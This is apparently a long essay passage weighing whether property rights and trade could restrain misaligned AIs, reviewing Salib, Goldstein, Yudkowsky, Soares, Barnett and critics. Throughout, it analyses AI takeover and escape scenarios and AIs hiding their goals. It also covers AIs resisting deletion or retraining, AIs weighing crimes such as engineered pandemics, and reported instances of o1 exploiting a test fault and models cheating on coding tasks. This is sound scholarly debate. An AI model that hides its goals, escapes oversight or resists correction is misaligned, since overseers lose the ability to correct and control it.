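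Salib and Goldstein use an example to explain how the damage a war would do protects the weaker side. Suppose a war between humans and an AI would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 percent, it can expect 72 percent from fighting, so it will prefer peace only if humans keep less than 28 percent. If the AI is certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, humans can keep nothing by bargaining.

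Salib and Goldstein still think that rights are more likely to reduce risk than to increase it, because conflict without rights is "practically assured" in their model. At worst, rights delay a war that was coming anyway. This argument depends on how likely war is without rights. Suppose humans would lose a war with a moderately powerful AI half the time. If war is certain without rights, their risk of defeat is 50 percent. If rights prevent that war but give the AI a 30 percent chance of outgrowing its need for humans and then winning, the risk falls to 30 percent. But if the chance of war without rights is only 40 percent, the original risk is 20 percent, and granting rights raises it to 30 percent. The case for rights is therefore strongest if humans are about to lose control.

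Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs would not be allowed to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. They might have to record what they used their computers for and give regulators copies of their weights. Salib and Goldstein would base penalties on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, even if it had harmed nobody yet. They also oppose rights to self-improvement, unsupervised copying and general privacy, because each could let AIs gain power quickly or secretly.

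Rights make such duties easier to enforce because an AI with savings has something to lose. A court could fine it for a small offense and reserve deletion for the worst ones. But the duties have to work before the AI becomes strong enough to ignore the court, and an AI that intends to become that strong will try to hide its progress. Salib suggested to Filan that the first such AI might agree not to improve itself rapidly if humans agreed not to keep building stronger competitors. This could suit both sides, although humans would have to make every AI company keep the promise.

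Salib and Goldstein also want humans to ensure that AIs would lose a lot by going to war. An emergency system might cripple the world's production of advanced chips if AIs took over, and the loss of those chips would hurt AIs more than people. Even an off switch that only sometimes worked would help. These measures could deter an AI that did not fear the law, but humans would then be relying on their power to do damage, as nuclear states do.

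### Could trade bring war closer?

Filan gave the example of a man who sends an AI computer chips so that it will remove a mole from his back. The AI uses the chips to get better at fighting before it removes the mole. If both sides expect AIs to become far stronger eventually, humans may decide to strike early, and AIs may decide to strike even earlier. Filan compared this to an argument he attributed to John von Neumann, that if America was going to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, it should do so today.

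Salib said people should be "medium worried" about this. He pointed out that the United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources but buys its coffee instead, because even the winner of a one-sided war loses something and trade can continue indefinitely. The example shows that a strong party may prefer to trade with a weak one, but Guatemalans grow coffee that Americans want, and a weak party with nothing to offer might be treated differently. Salib also recognized that trade may fail to keep the peace if the two sides want something they can't divide, such as world dominance.

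Wars also start when the two sides disagree about their chances of winning. Filan wondered whether small contests between humans and AIs could show who would win without a real war. Salib hadn't thought much about it, but agreed that good tests of what AIs can do would serve a similar purpose.

A model with only two players can't represent wars between AIs. Two AIs that each valued trade with humans might still fight each other for land or energy and kill many people in the process. Hanson's argument covers this danger better because he expects AIs to need law mainly to keep the peace among themselves.

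### Would companies build AIs that keep their wages?

A company that trains an AI currently decides when it runs and keeps everything it earns. Filan suspected that taking away this control and income would amount to a pause in AI development, because nobody would spend billions on a machine that could leave. Salib accepted that suddenly granting AIs full rights might have this effect. Companies might move to countries without such laws, or build AIs that don't pursue goals of their own.

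Salib proposed a compromise in which an AI would owe its maker perhaps 15 or 20 percent of its revenue until investors had earned a hundred times what they put in. He compared this to OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which hadn't stopped people from investing. An AI might also accept such a deal, since nobody would have created it without one. Filan liked the cap because a permanent charge would make some trade between humans and AIs unprofitable.

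But even a temporary charge may be too high. Hanson expects competition to push AIs' wages down to about their running costs. At a 15 percent rate, an AI that earned $10 an hour and cost $9.90 to run would owe its maker $1.50 and lose $1.40 an hour. The charge could work for AIs with unusual abilities and few competitors, at least for a while. A charge on profit would avoid the losses, but in a competitive market it would bring the maker very little.

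Safety tests raise another problem. If a company deletes an AI that fails a test, the AI has the same reason to resist that it had as property, even if it now has rights. Salib suggested that a worrying result could instead lead to stricter duties for the AI. One that resembled the paperclip maximizer, for example, might have to report how it used its metal. He had no good answer for an AI that valued human suffering above all else, because trade could not make such an AI safe.

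### Which AIs would have rights?

Salib avoids the question of whether AIs are persons. He would give rights to AIs, conscious or not, that are capable enough to threaten humans and can plan around what others will do. A program that only plays Go or predicts how proteins fold wouldn't qualify.

Filan noted that an AI acquires these abilities gradually during training. Once it qualifies for rights, it might object to further training that could change its goals. Its makers could free that version and train a copy, but the free version might not welcome a more capable competitor. Salib hadn't considered this problem. He thought that if AIs could refuse further training, their abilities might stop rising soon after they reached human level, which might be good.

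It is also unclear what counts as one AI. An AI might be a set of weights, the weights plus the software around them, or a single conversation. Salib would choose whichever definition made contracts and courts work best. He noted that the law once gave property to households, under the father's control, and that a corporation can sign a contract although thousands of people with different aims work for it. He and Filan agreed that it makes more sense to treat several AIs as one if they have similar goals and can communicate.

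Whether the law treats copies of an AI as one owner or many affects whether punishment works. If a million copies with the same goal count as a million owners, fining one does little to deter the rest, who can carry on with the plan. Treating them as one owner lets a fine reach everything they have, but it also makes them a single party with enormous wealth.

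## Why pessimists expect neither trade nor respect for human property

In Salib and Goldstein's model, repeated trade keeps the peace only while humans have something AIs want to buy. Alignment pessimists expect this to last a short time at best. They expect AIs to then take whatever humans still own, including the land and sunlight that keep people alive.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues that superintelligences, AIs far more capable than humanity, wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because they would lose little by doing so. Some people who want faster AI development aren't worried, because the solar system is so large that AIs could easily leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky agrees that the loss would be small. If superintelligences surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up only 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰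 of the Sun's output, about one part in 2.2 billion. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault won't send a stranger that amount just because he can afford to.

Yudkowsky grants that Arnault would spend $77 on something he wanted. But if Arnault paid for $77 projects at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them and would probably never reach any particular one. Sparing Earth would likewise take few of the AIs' resources, but that helps humans only if the AIs care at least slightly about doing it. If they do, they wouldn't need to leave humans all of Earth's sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough to power eight billion bodies.

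Yudkowsky also has to explain why AIs would want nearly all of the Sun's energy. He argues that if an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its maker would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training for this rewards persistence. In one security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model found a second fault, started the program itself and made it print the secret text. This one test is weak evidence that an AI would want a whole star. The commercial argument is stronger, because even one ambitious AI among many easygoing ones could use a great deal of sunlight.

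But an ambitious AI might have to buy its sunlight. Arnault doesn't steal $77 from strangers, even though he wouldn't give it to them. The small sum also makes theft less attractive, because even a tiny risk of losing everything would outweigh the gain. So if law protects Earth's sunlight, Yudkowsky's conclusion requires that the AIs face practically no risk of being punished or becoming the next victims.

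### Trade with a much better worker

Yudkowsky compares buying sunlight from a superintelligence to selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77. Arnault may like cookies, but he can buy one for less elsewhere. The usual objection is that comparative advantage lets a weak producer sell to a strong one.

| | Designs in an hour | Repairs in an hour | Designs given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
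| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Human | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up ten designs for each repair it does, while the human gives up only two. Both therefore gain from trading at any rate between two and ten designs per repair. At a rate of five, the human spends her hour on half a repair and trades it for 2.5 designs, when she could have made only one design herself. The AI would have given up five designs to do the same half-repair, so it gains 2.5.

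Now suppose the land and energy that keep the human alive would let the AI make 50 more designs an hour. If the AI takes them, it gains 50 designs an hour and loses the 2.5 it was gaining from trade. Even if she worked for nothing, her labor would be worth only five designs an hour to the AI.

If a court protects her title to the land, the AI has to pay her to use it. She can charge up to 50 designs an hour in rent, far more than she could earn by working, and buy what she needs elsewhere. If she rents the land from someone else, the AI can outbid her and she has to leave. She may then starve even though nobody has broken the law. Comparative advantage is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends only on whether she owns the land.

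The AI's chance of getting away with theft matters much more than its gains from trade. If a failed theft merely ended the trade, the AI should attempt it whenever the chance of success was above 5 percent, because 5 percent of the 50 designs an hour it would gain from theft equals the 2.5 it gains from trade. If other AIs would destroy it for failing, it would be risking 1,002.5 designs an hour to get 1,050, so it should attempt the theft only if the chance of success was above 95.5 percent. Without any trade, that threshold would still be 95.2 percent. An earlier LessWrong post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already have guarantees against theft, but those guarantees have to come from something else.

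### What the horses show

Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage didn't keep horses out of glue factories when cars arrived. The economist Tyler Cowen had earlier asked where exactly the theory fails, in Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012).

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (Sherrinford, 2024) argues that the theory of comparative advantage never covered horses. In the economist David Ricardo's standard example, England and Portugal produce more cloth and wine in total if each specializes. Trade benefits both because either can refuse it and supply itself, but horses couldn't refuse. Sherrinford imagines a version in which England's dictator conquers Portugal. The dictator would still divide the work efficiently, but the Portuguese would get only what he chose to leave them.

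Comparative advantage shows that specialization can increase total output and that nobody who is free to refuse a trade ends up worse off than if left alone, but it doesn't show that trading with someone is more profitable than robbing them. Europeans could have become richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, as Sherrinford notes, but they may have become richer still by taking it.

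It also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Lermen (2025), in *Comparative advantage and AI*, criticizes a website by Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. The site divides work between ten humans and ten AIs, but people could run more than ten AIs. In the example above, suppose anyone can run another copy of the AI for $2,000 an hour. Each copy does 100 repairs an hour, so competition pushes the price of a repair toward $20, and a human earns $10 an hour. If the cost of a copy falls to $2 an hour, a repair costs two cents and the human earns one cent an hour, which she can't live on even though repairs are still her best job.

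Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* (2026) expects scarce computing power to make machines specialize and leave people the work that needs judgment. This helps people only while computing power stays expensive. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, says he meant only that well-paid human jobs might survive. According to a commenter on Lermen's post, Smith also accepts that humans could be in trouble if they had to outbid AIs for electricity or farmland. Dillon's *On comparative advantage and AGI* (2025) defends Krier, who had acknowledged that comparative advantage alone wouldn't ensure that humans flourish. The pessimists have therefore refuted a popular argument that its better-informed users had already qualified.

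*AGI will not make labor worthless* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives several reasons why people may do better than horses. AIs may not replace every human skill, whereas engines could replace horses completely. People can also use new tools, and they own the AIs and will spend some of the profits on one another's services. This last reason seems the most durable because it could hold even if AIs did everything better than people, but it depends on people keeping what they own.

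The American horse population fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959 and has since recovered to about 6.65 million, according to a commenter on Sherrinford's post. Many of today's horses are alive because people enjoy riding them. Few pessimists would object to AIs that similarly enjoyed having humans around, but they don't expect anyone to succeed in building such AIs.

### Would an indifferent AI bother to kill us?

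*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) considers an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. Soares argues that it would use up the biosphere as long as doing so yielded more energy than it took, however much energy the AI could get elsewhere. If it also enclosed the Sun, Earth would freeze. He adds that humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first, so killing the humans might be easier than watching them forever.

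Soares argues that an AI will stop buying from people once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner. The argument applies even to people who do useful work, because the material they are made of could do more.

Christiano objected in the comments that Soares hadn't asked how much the AI would gain by killing humans. Christiano guessed that it would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, a range that includes Yudkowsky's figure for sunlight. Keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month. Since the AI would give up so little by sparing humans, even a very slight preference for their survival would be enough. Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than this on protecting nature and honoring gods they don't believe in. Another commenter answered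 the point about rival AIs by arguing that giving each human several superintelligent guards wouldn't take many more resources than keeping the human alive.

Christiano thought an AI takeover had roughly an even chance of killing billions of people, most likely through war between AIs. An AI that gains a few days by wrecking Earth hardly increases the total resources available to AIs, but it may win a much larger share of them. If he is right, humans have a strong interest in law between AIs even if most AIs are mildly fond of humans.

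Soares replied that he expected one AI to win too quickly for long fights over resources to occur. He also thought that an AI which cared slightly about something like humans might replace us with an improved imitation. He had meant only to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do, and Christiano's objection doesn't refute that explanation. But the law-abiding economy view also covers indifferent AIs, and fear of punishment could restrain them even without the slight preference Christiano describes. Soares leaves out that possibility because he assumes that nobody can punish the AI.

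### Ants and mosquitoes

Pessimists sometimes say that AIs won't trade with us for the same reason that we don't trade with ants. The usual explanation is that ants are weak and have nothing we want. Grace (2023), in *We don’t trade with ants*, disagrees. Ants could do things for us that we can't get by force, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, carrying glue into tiny cracks, and leaving our houses in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden.

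Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises the pay to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Human cleaners cost about $35 an hour. Meat ants take weeks to strip the carcass of a small animal, which she calculates is roughly 70 grams a day. That is more than the 50 grams or so of crumbs that she guesses fall on the floor of a small cafeteria.

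According to Grace, we can't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. But AIs can talk to us. Even "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a useful offer, and nobody needs advanced concepts to understand it.

When a reader raised her argument under Lermen's post, Lermen answered that ants would be too simple to follow instructions even if they had a language, and that humans might be too simple to follow a superintelligence's. He added that we can't build robots as small as ants, whereas a superintelligence could build better workers than us. Another commenter suggested mosquitoes as a clearer example. Wiping them out would be difficult and might harm the environment, so people would probably prefer to give them stored blood in exchange for not biting. The reply was that people may soon be able to eradicate mosquitoes anyway. The commenter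 answered that technology would also make stored blood cheaper, and that what matters is which option costs less.

Grace has shown that great power doesn't by itself rule out trade. But she concedes that AIs may eventually do everything humans can, whereas ants can do many things humans can't. Being able to talk with AIs also doesn't guarantee humans a good price. If no law stops it, an AI won't pay a person more to leave her land than it would cost to remove her by force.

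### A law that leaves humans out

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether superintelligences would keep humans as trading partners. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*, two central points are that humans are almost never the most efficient way to get something done and that AIs are unlikely to care about us even slightly.

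Another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, deals with property. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't sure there will be many separate AIs in need of law. One AI might get ahead and stay ahead, or several might jointly build a successor that pursues a combination of their goals. They think the outcome is hard to predict, and that a plan for safety shouldn't depend on AIs having trouble cooperating.

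Even if there are many AIs, they can agree on what each of them owns without agreeing that humans own most of Earth. Assadi answers that taking one owner's property makes every other owner fear being next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if you see a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you don't conclude that he will rob you too.

The comparison with the hen is poor in one respect, because the hen has never owned anything under the farmer's law. Suppose a human owns a house worth 100 and owes 60 of it to a bank run by AIs. An AI that seized the house would also rob the bank. Following Hanson's advice to mix human and AI institutions would create many such connections. But the AIs could agree to pay the bank its 60 and divide the owner's 40 among themselves, and the bank would then have no reason to object. How much shared institutions complicate expropriation therefore depends on how easily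 AIs can make side agreements.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to be very good at this. The 2008 debate had already raised the possibility that AIs could inspect each other's minds. The supplement adds that AIs might redesign themselves so that other AIs can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI that they all trust. Humans couldn't safely join such an arrangement, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

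Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws say that mice make all the big decisions and own most of the property. It is easy to predict that the humans living there will take over, though not when. This is a good argument against expecting humans to keep most of the world's wealth while AIs do all the work. It is weaker if humans own only 1 percent of the wealth and don't govern. The humans in the city might leave the mice a small park, but mainly because they liked mice or thought the park was too small to argue over.

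History provides better evidence than the examples of hens or mice. European settlers enforced property law among themselves while taking land from Native Americans. One commenter on Lermen's post rightly objected to the idea that the two groups hardly traded. The fur and deerskin trades were large, Massachusetts for a time accepted the shell beads called wampum as money, and settlers bought large areas of land. Yet this trade didn't prevent dispossession, and settlers still valued the titles they held among themselves. This is a serious problem for the view that a partial breakdown of property must spread. However, the two peoples mostly lived under separate governments, which Hanson warns against.

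### Who would own the galaxies?

Some writers assume that human property will survive and ask who will own most of it. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in an essay on capital that inequality could grow without limit once machines can replace all labor. Owners who invested well would eventually hold nearly everything. *Dos Capital*, a response, lists the essay's unstated assumptions: humans remain the main owners of capital, they still invest sensibly although AIs are much smarter, and everyone respects private property indefinitely, however large the holdings. If that list is accurate, the essay can't serve as evidence that human property is safe, because it assumes so.

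In *On Owning Galaxies*, published on 6 January 2026, Simon Lermen attacks the idea that shares in OpenAI may one day be worth whole galaxies. He argues that property always rests on someone's power to defend it. A property title is an entry in a government database, and a superintelligence could ignore it. He gives the example of the Aztecs, who were rich but lost their gold to the better-armed Spanish. Lermen also doubts that a chief executive whose AI obeyed him alone would resign because the board had a legal right to dismiss him.

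Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he grants that many AIs might respect one another's property but not humans', much as people ignore the territorial marks dogs leave on trees.

One commenter turned the example around, pointing out that wolf packs keep to surprisingly strict territories without courts. The biologist John Maynard Smith explained how such respect can arise. Suppose two equally strong animals want something worth 50, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that leaves it 150 worse off. If both always fight, each gains 25 on average from winning and loses 75 from injuries, for a net loss of 50. Both do better under a rule that whoever arrived first keeps the prize. Property can therefore exist without kindness or a state. But the result depends on the two being closely matched. If one of them wins 99 percent of fights, fighting is worth 48 to it on average, and it has little reason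 to respect the other's claim. The wolf example is therefore much better evidence that AIs would have property among themselves than that they would respect human property.

Lermen also argues that a superintelligence could take people's assets without violence, by persuading them to sign the assets away in a legally binding way. This is awkward for the idea of a law-abiding economy because a lawful sale alarms nobody and sets no dangerous precedent. Even a small risk would add up over time. If each person had a 2 percent chance each year of being talked out of everything they owned, about half would have lost their property after 35 years.

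The law has ways to protect people from bad bargains. Courts can cancel contracts that one side obtained by deception, if they recognize the manipulation. A trust can stop its beneficiary from selling the assets, but a person who can't sell anything can't trade much. Humans could also hire AIs to advise them, though those advisers would have to be loyal. It would probably be wise to stop people from selling what they need to live on and let them risk the rest.

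### Scott Alexander's reply

In a reply to Lermen in the comments, Scott Alexander agreed that it wasn't obvious property would survive, but thought the possibility deserved consideration. AI companies train their models to follow specifications, which are documents that describe how the models should behave. Alexander expected future specifications to still require AIs to serve their users well and obey national law. He thought the change from AIs that work like good remote employees to superintelligence might happen too quickly for anyone to replace this approach. Money could then survive partly because the people in charge were rich and partly because nobody had time to organize a revolution.

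Alexander thought a chief executive would find it hard to add a secret instruction for the models to obey him personally. The executive would need the cooperation of the people who train and test the models, and shareholders and the government would object if they found out. Alexander compared this to the head of a hospital trying to get the staff to poison patients he disliked.

If the AIs do obey the law, ordinary people might need very little property. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Alexander calculates that $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million if the economy grew a hundredfold. People without savings could stay as well off as they are now if charity and government redistributed 1 percent of all wealth. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government.

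Several commenters doubted that the AIs would follow their specifications. One pointed out that current models cheat on programming tasks, and concluded that they haven't absorbed the rules they were trained on. Another replied that developers accidentally reward this cheating during training, so it may not mean that the models disregard the rules more generally. Alexander said he hadn't meant that today's models were fully aligned. He said that no existing method is reliable in every situation, but that if humanity survives, it will have found one that is, and he saw no reason why it shouldn't be an improved version of the current one.

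Lermen answered that a model can be trained on a document without understanding it, and can understand it without wanting to follow it. He also thought that OpenAI's specification at the time was written for chatbots that answer requests and gave little guidance for an AI that could seize power. He added that if a company used automated researchers to build a superintelligence, it might apply the specification only after the system existed.

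Other commenters worried more about the people in charge. One compared OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to Stalin, who took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to important positions. Alexander replied that Altman hadn't managed to keep his safety researchers from quitting and founding competitors. Another commenter suggested that an executive could take over through a series of harmless-looking steps, such as keeping the right to publish new versions of the specification and replacing it at the last moment. Someone else asked whether a whole company might train an AI to serve the company's interests at everyone else's expense, which would require no conspiracy against colleagues. The departures from OpenAI are some evidence against a secret plot by one executive, but weaker evidence against a plan that would benefit all of a company's employees.

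One commenter suggested that even a small group controlling a superintelligence might use existing shareholdings as a focal point for dividing the gains, though he thought this unlikely. A critic replied that conspirators would more naturally take equal shares, since the largest shareholders might not be in the group.

Alexander's reply supports the law-abiding economy less than it may seem to. The view is supposed to make misaligned AIs safe, but he wrote that if AI is misaligned, "obviously nobody gets anything", which is also what the pessimists think. In his account, human property survives because engineers succeed in making AIs that obey the law. Such AIs would also obey changes to the law, so if a legislature canceled old shareholdings or taxed them away, the AIs would help carry out the decision.

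## Barnett's case for legal freedom for unaligned AIs

Alexander expected human property to survive if engineers could make AIs obey the law. Matthew Barnett thinks that most unaligned AIs would obey it too, if the law gave them enough to lose by breaking it. He argued this in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2024. A few months later he co-founded Mechanize, the company where Assadi works.

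Barnett draws on Salib and Goldstein, who model AIs as one side in a possible war. He is more concerned with an individual AI that has to decide whether to reveal what it wants. His argument has five steps.

1. Within about a decade, developers will build AIs that make long-term plans and act on their own, and some will have goals that humans don't share.
2. The earliest of these AIs will be too weak to take over the world.
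3. While they are property, their owners can alter them or shut them down at any time, so they have reason to hide their goals or escape.
4. If the law lets them own themselves, earn money and make contracts, most of them will do better by working openly.
5. The habits and institutions of this trade will still restrain AIs that are strong enough to take over.

Barnett argues for every part of the case except the claim about stronger AIs, which the post leaves unstated. Yet the case depends mostly on that claim. An AI too weak to take over can't cause the disaster that alignment pessimists fear, whether or not it has rights, so human safety depends mainly on what AIs do once they are stronger.

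Suppose an AI wants paperclips, and escaping would let it make 100 tons of them. If it tries to escape and fails, its owner deletes it. If it stays, it does office work and makes no paperclips, so even a one in ten chance of escape is worth taking. If the law instead lets it keep its wages, which will buy 30 tons, a crime worth 100 tons is worth trying only if the chance of success is above 30 percent. Legal freedom makes this AI much safer for now. But a more capable AI will have a better chance of getting away with the crime, and once that chance passes 30 percent, the crime is worth trying despite the wages.

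Barnett wouldn't free every AI that asked. He thought the language models of 2024 had no stable preferences, so neither legal threats nor offers of freedom would influence them. He also regards rights as compatible with AI control, meaning security measures designed to stop AIs from doing harm even if they want to. If alignment turned out to be easy, he thinks humans would lose little by freeing AIs, because an aligned AI could give its wages to the people it cares about.

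### Would an AI accept the offer?

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control, preferred to both pay AIs and guard against them, as a bank pays its tellers but makes it hard for them to steal. Barnett replied under *Consider granting AIs freedom* that an AI without rights couldn't count on keeping the money. He asked readers to imagine that aliens had made them in a laboratory. The aliens promise to pay anyone who admits to disagreeing with them, but they may freeze that person first and pay later. Few people would confess, because the aliens might break their promise and a frozen person can't pursue any goals in the meantime. Barnett gave the same answer to a commenter who suggested storing misaligned AIs rather than deleting them, then rewarding them later for having cooperated.

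Shlegeris agreed that a promise would work better if courts enforced it, but thought the difference was one of degree, because a government can revoke legal rights. He seems right. Suppose humans promise an AI 100, and the AI thinks they have a 50 percent chance of keeping the promise without a law and an 80 percent chance with one. The offer is worth 50 without the law and 80 with it. If rebellion is worth 60 to the AI, it accepts the offer only with the law. If rebellion is worth 40, it accepts either way, and if rebellion is worth 90, it rebels either way.

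AIs' pay could also be too low to matter. In a comment on Barnett's January 2025 post, *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Lukas Finnveden argued, as Hanson had, that copying would push AIs' wages down to their running costs. Barnett thought early AIs might earn more than that, because capital is now plentiful compared with labor. He imagined OpenAI's GPT-4o selling its work for $20 a month, which would cover its hosting and might leave some money over.

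He added that he saw nothing inherently wrong with AIs earning subsistence wages. Such wages would weaken his safety argument, even if they may be fair to the AIs. In the example above, an AI that spends all its wages on staying switched on can't buy any paperclips. Unless it expected better pay later, honest work would be worth almost nothing to it, and nearly any chance of a successful crime would be tempting.

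### Byrnes and the burglars

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, Barnett's main critic in the comments, compared the proposal to stopping burglary by handing burglars the money. He argued that whatever the law forbids, AIs that want to do it will look for a way. If AIs may not own property, some will try to own it secretly, and if they may, some will still look for ways to do what remains illegal, such as stockpiling weapons or releasing diseases. So he thought humans would have to keep watching AIs in either case. And if engineers could make AIs that didn't want to release diseases, they could also make AIs that didn't want property.

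Barnett answered that different goals don't cause conflict by themselves. He cited a 1995 work by the political scientist James Fearon, who attributed wars between rational parties to failures of bargaining. Barnett argued that few goals require breaking the law, and that an AI that wants paperclips can buy them. Byrnes then softened his claim that a capable AI would be deceptive and hostile whenever it wanted what others didn't want it to have. He now wrote that it would always look for deceptive and hostile plans but might not find a good one.

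Barnett made the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. Law can't stop an AI from looking for a profitable crime, but it can make such crimes rarer. The comparison to burglars is also poor, because a free AI has to work for its money.

Byrnes made a stronger argument with a more specific case. An AI that wants paperclips can get more of them by owning property, and may get more still by also starting a pandemic. He imagined an AI bound by contract to humans who manage their part of the business badly. The AI could double its wealth by killing them with an engineered disease, with a 40 percent chance of being caught. If it would lose everything when caught, an AI with wealth of 100 would have 120 on average after the crime. To deter it, the police would have to catch such criminals more than half the time.

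In theory, humans could pay the AI to leave them alone, and both sides would gain. But Byrnes pointed out that this is extortion, and that the same AI or another could come back five minutes later and demand far more. He also thought AIs would agree among themselves to kill humans and take their property. He expected that as humans grew weaker, the AIs would offer worse bargains, until the only offer left was a painless death for those who didn't resist.

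Barnett replied that in the near future a pandemic would damage the economy and the survivors would retaliate. This is a reasonable answer while humans still control most of the physical world and AIs still need the human economy. For the longer term, he argued that as humans lost influence, harming them would become easier but less useful. Hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone today, but if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, other people might have reason to fight them.

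That covers AIs that would attack humans for blocking their plans, but not AIs that want the land humans live on. Many hunter-gatherers lost their land to farmers who had little reason to fear them. Barnett partly anticipated this by considering wild animals, which people kill by clearing forests even though the animals are no threat. He gave three reasons to think humans would fare better. Humans can negotiate and make agreements. They might upgrade their own minds or move them onto computers. And AIs might protect less capable agents because newer AIs could one day surpass them too.

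Barnett replied only briefly to the objection that AIs could jointly take everything, and he admitted that he hadn't fully defended his reply. He thought such scenarios wouldn't leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. This doesn't follow, because if total wealth grows from 100 to 10,000 and the AIs take all of it, humans go from 100 to nothing.

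### Instinct or culture

Byrnes thought Barnett was relying on something specific to humans. Most people never seriously plan a theft or a murder, so they never weigh the gain against the risk of prison. They want to do what looks good to the people they respect, and Byrnes believes evolution built this drive into the brain. He guessed that about 1 percent of people lack it. The other 99 percent feel that the rules are right and will punish violators even when they lose something by doing so. If nearly everyone lacked the drive, so would nearly all police officers, judges, soldiers and tax inspectors.

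Barnett answered that people avoid deception mainly because it tends to fail. When it works, it spreads, as cheating with ChatGPT has among students. Societies then change the rules, for example by moving schoolwork into supervised rooms. He thought inborn motives, such as preferring a room at 20 degrees Celsius to one at 10, were more basic. Property, contracts and banks developed through cultural trial and error, and people only later came to care about them for their own sake. He expected rational AIs facing similar problems to develop similar motives.

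On 12 December 2024 Byrnes replied that these explanations don't compete. He argued that culture determines which rules people follow, but an inborn drive makes them want to follow their culture's rules, whatever those are. Barnett didn't answer this argument, and his history of property doesn't rebut it. The example of cheating supports Byrnes, because it shows how fast a rule can collapse once people benefit from breaking it. Schools can repair the damage because the people who run them still want honest results. In a society of purely selfish AIs, the officials responsible for repairing it would be looking for ways to profit from the cheating.

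Byrnes also described a pathological liar he knew who had become head of research at a major university. One career proves little about how often dishonesty pays. His larger assumption, that AIs will lack the human drive to fit in, is also uncertain. Alex Mallen, another commenter, thought early AIs might have humanlike personalities because they learn from human data, and that treating them with suspicion could bring out resentful or deceptive traits. He still wanted humans to keep control until they had good evidence that AIs could be trusted. If Mallen is right about their personalities, AIs may obey the law more readily than Byrnes expects, but partly because they resemble humans and not only because obedience pays.

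A commenter called aogara argued that corporations and states are a better test than individuals, because they pursue their own interests quite ruthlessly and institutions still keep most of them within limits. Byrnes replied that humans run corporations and states, and humans need breathable air. He added that corporations lobby to weaken the rules and sometimes hide the harm their products do. An AI could also copy itself to create a huge workforce with identical goals, whereas a company has to hire people who want different things.

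Barnett's best reason to expect trade to restrain much stronger AIs is therefore that they would fear becoming outdated themselves. This fear would restrain them if AIs of many generations owned property under the same law as humans, since the older ones would want to protect their property from the newest. It would fail to do so if a new generation could defeat all the earlier ones together, or if AIs protected their own predecessors but not humans. In June 2025 Shlegeris wrote that the main disagreement was about how AI would develop, and that Barnett expected its capabilities to grow much more gradually and be spread more widely.

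### Mechanize's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

In November 2025, Barnett and his fellow founders defended the expectation of gradual progress in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't discuss property or rights for AIs in it. They complain that the book offers parables in place of evidence, and that its theory makes no clear predictions about AIs weaker than a superintelligence, so nobody can test it in time. They also reject the book's comparison of AI training with evolution, because evolution shapes a brain only indirectly, through genes, while training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly. They think this makes the results of training much easier to predict.

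Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers get only one try, because methods tested on weak AIs have to work the first time on an AI strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of Microsoft, which nobody can easily shut down but which can't easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but not others, and they expect engineers to find and fix problems during it. They point out that OpenAI made its models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by correcting faults in one version after another.

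A middle stage would help, but S.K., a LessWrong user, objects in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* that no known AI could yet survive without humans or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. An AI that obeys only because it is too weak to win may behave exactly like one that would always obey. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point with imaginary dragons that roast their keepers once grown, however slowly they grew up. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. This leaves open whether mature AIs would join forces against humans, a question Barnett had also left open in his exchange with Byrnes.

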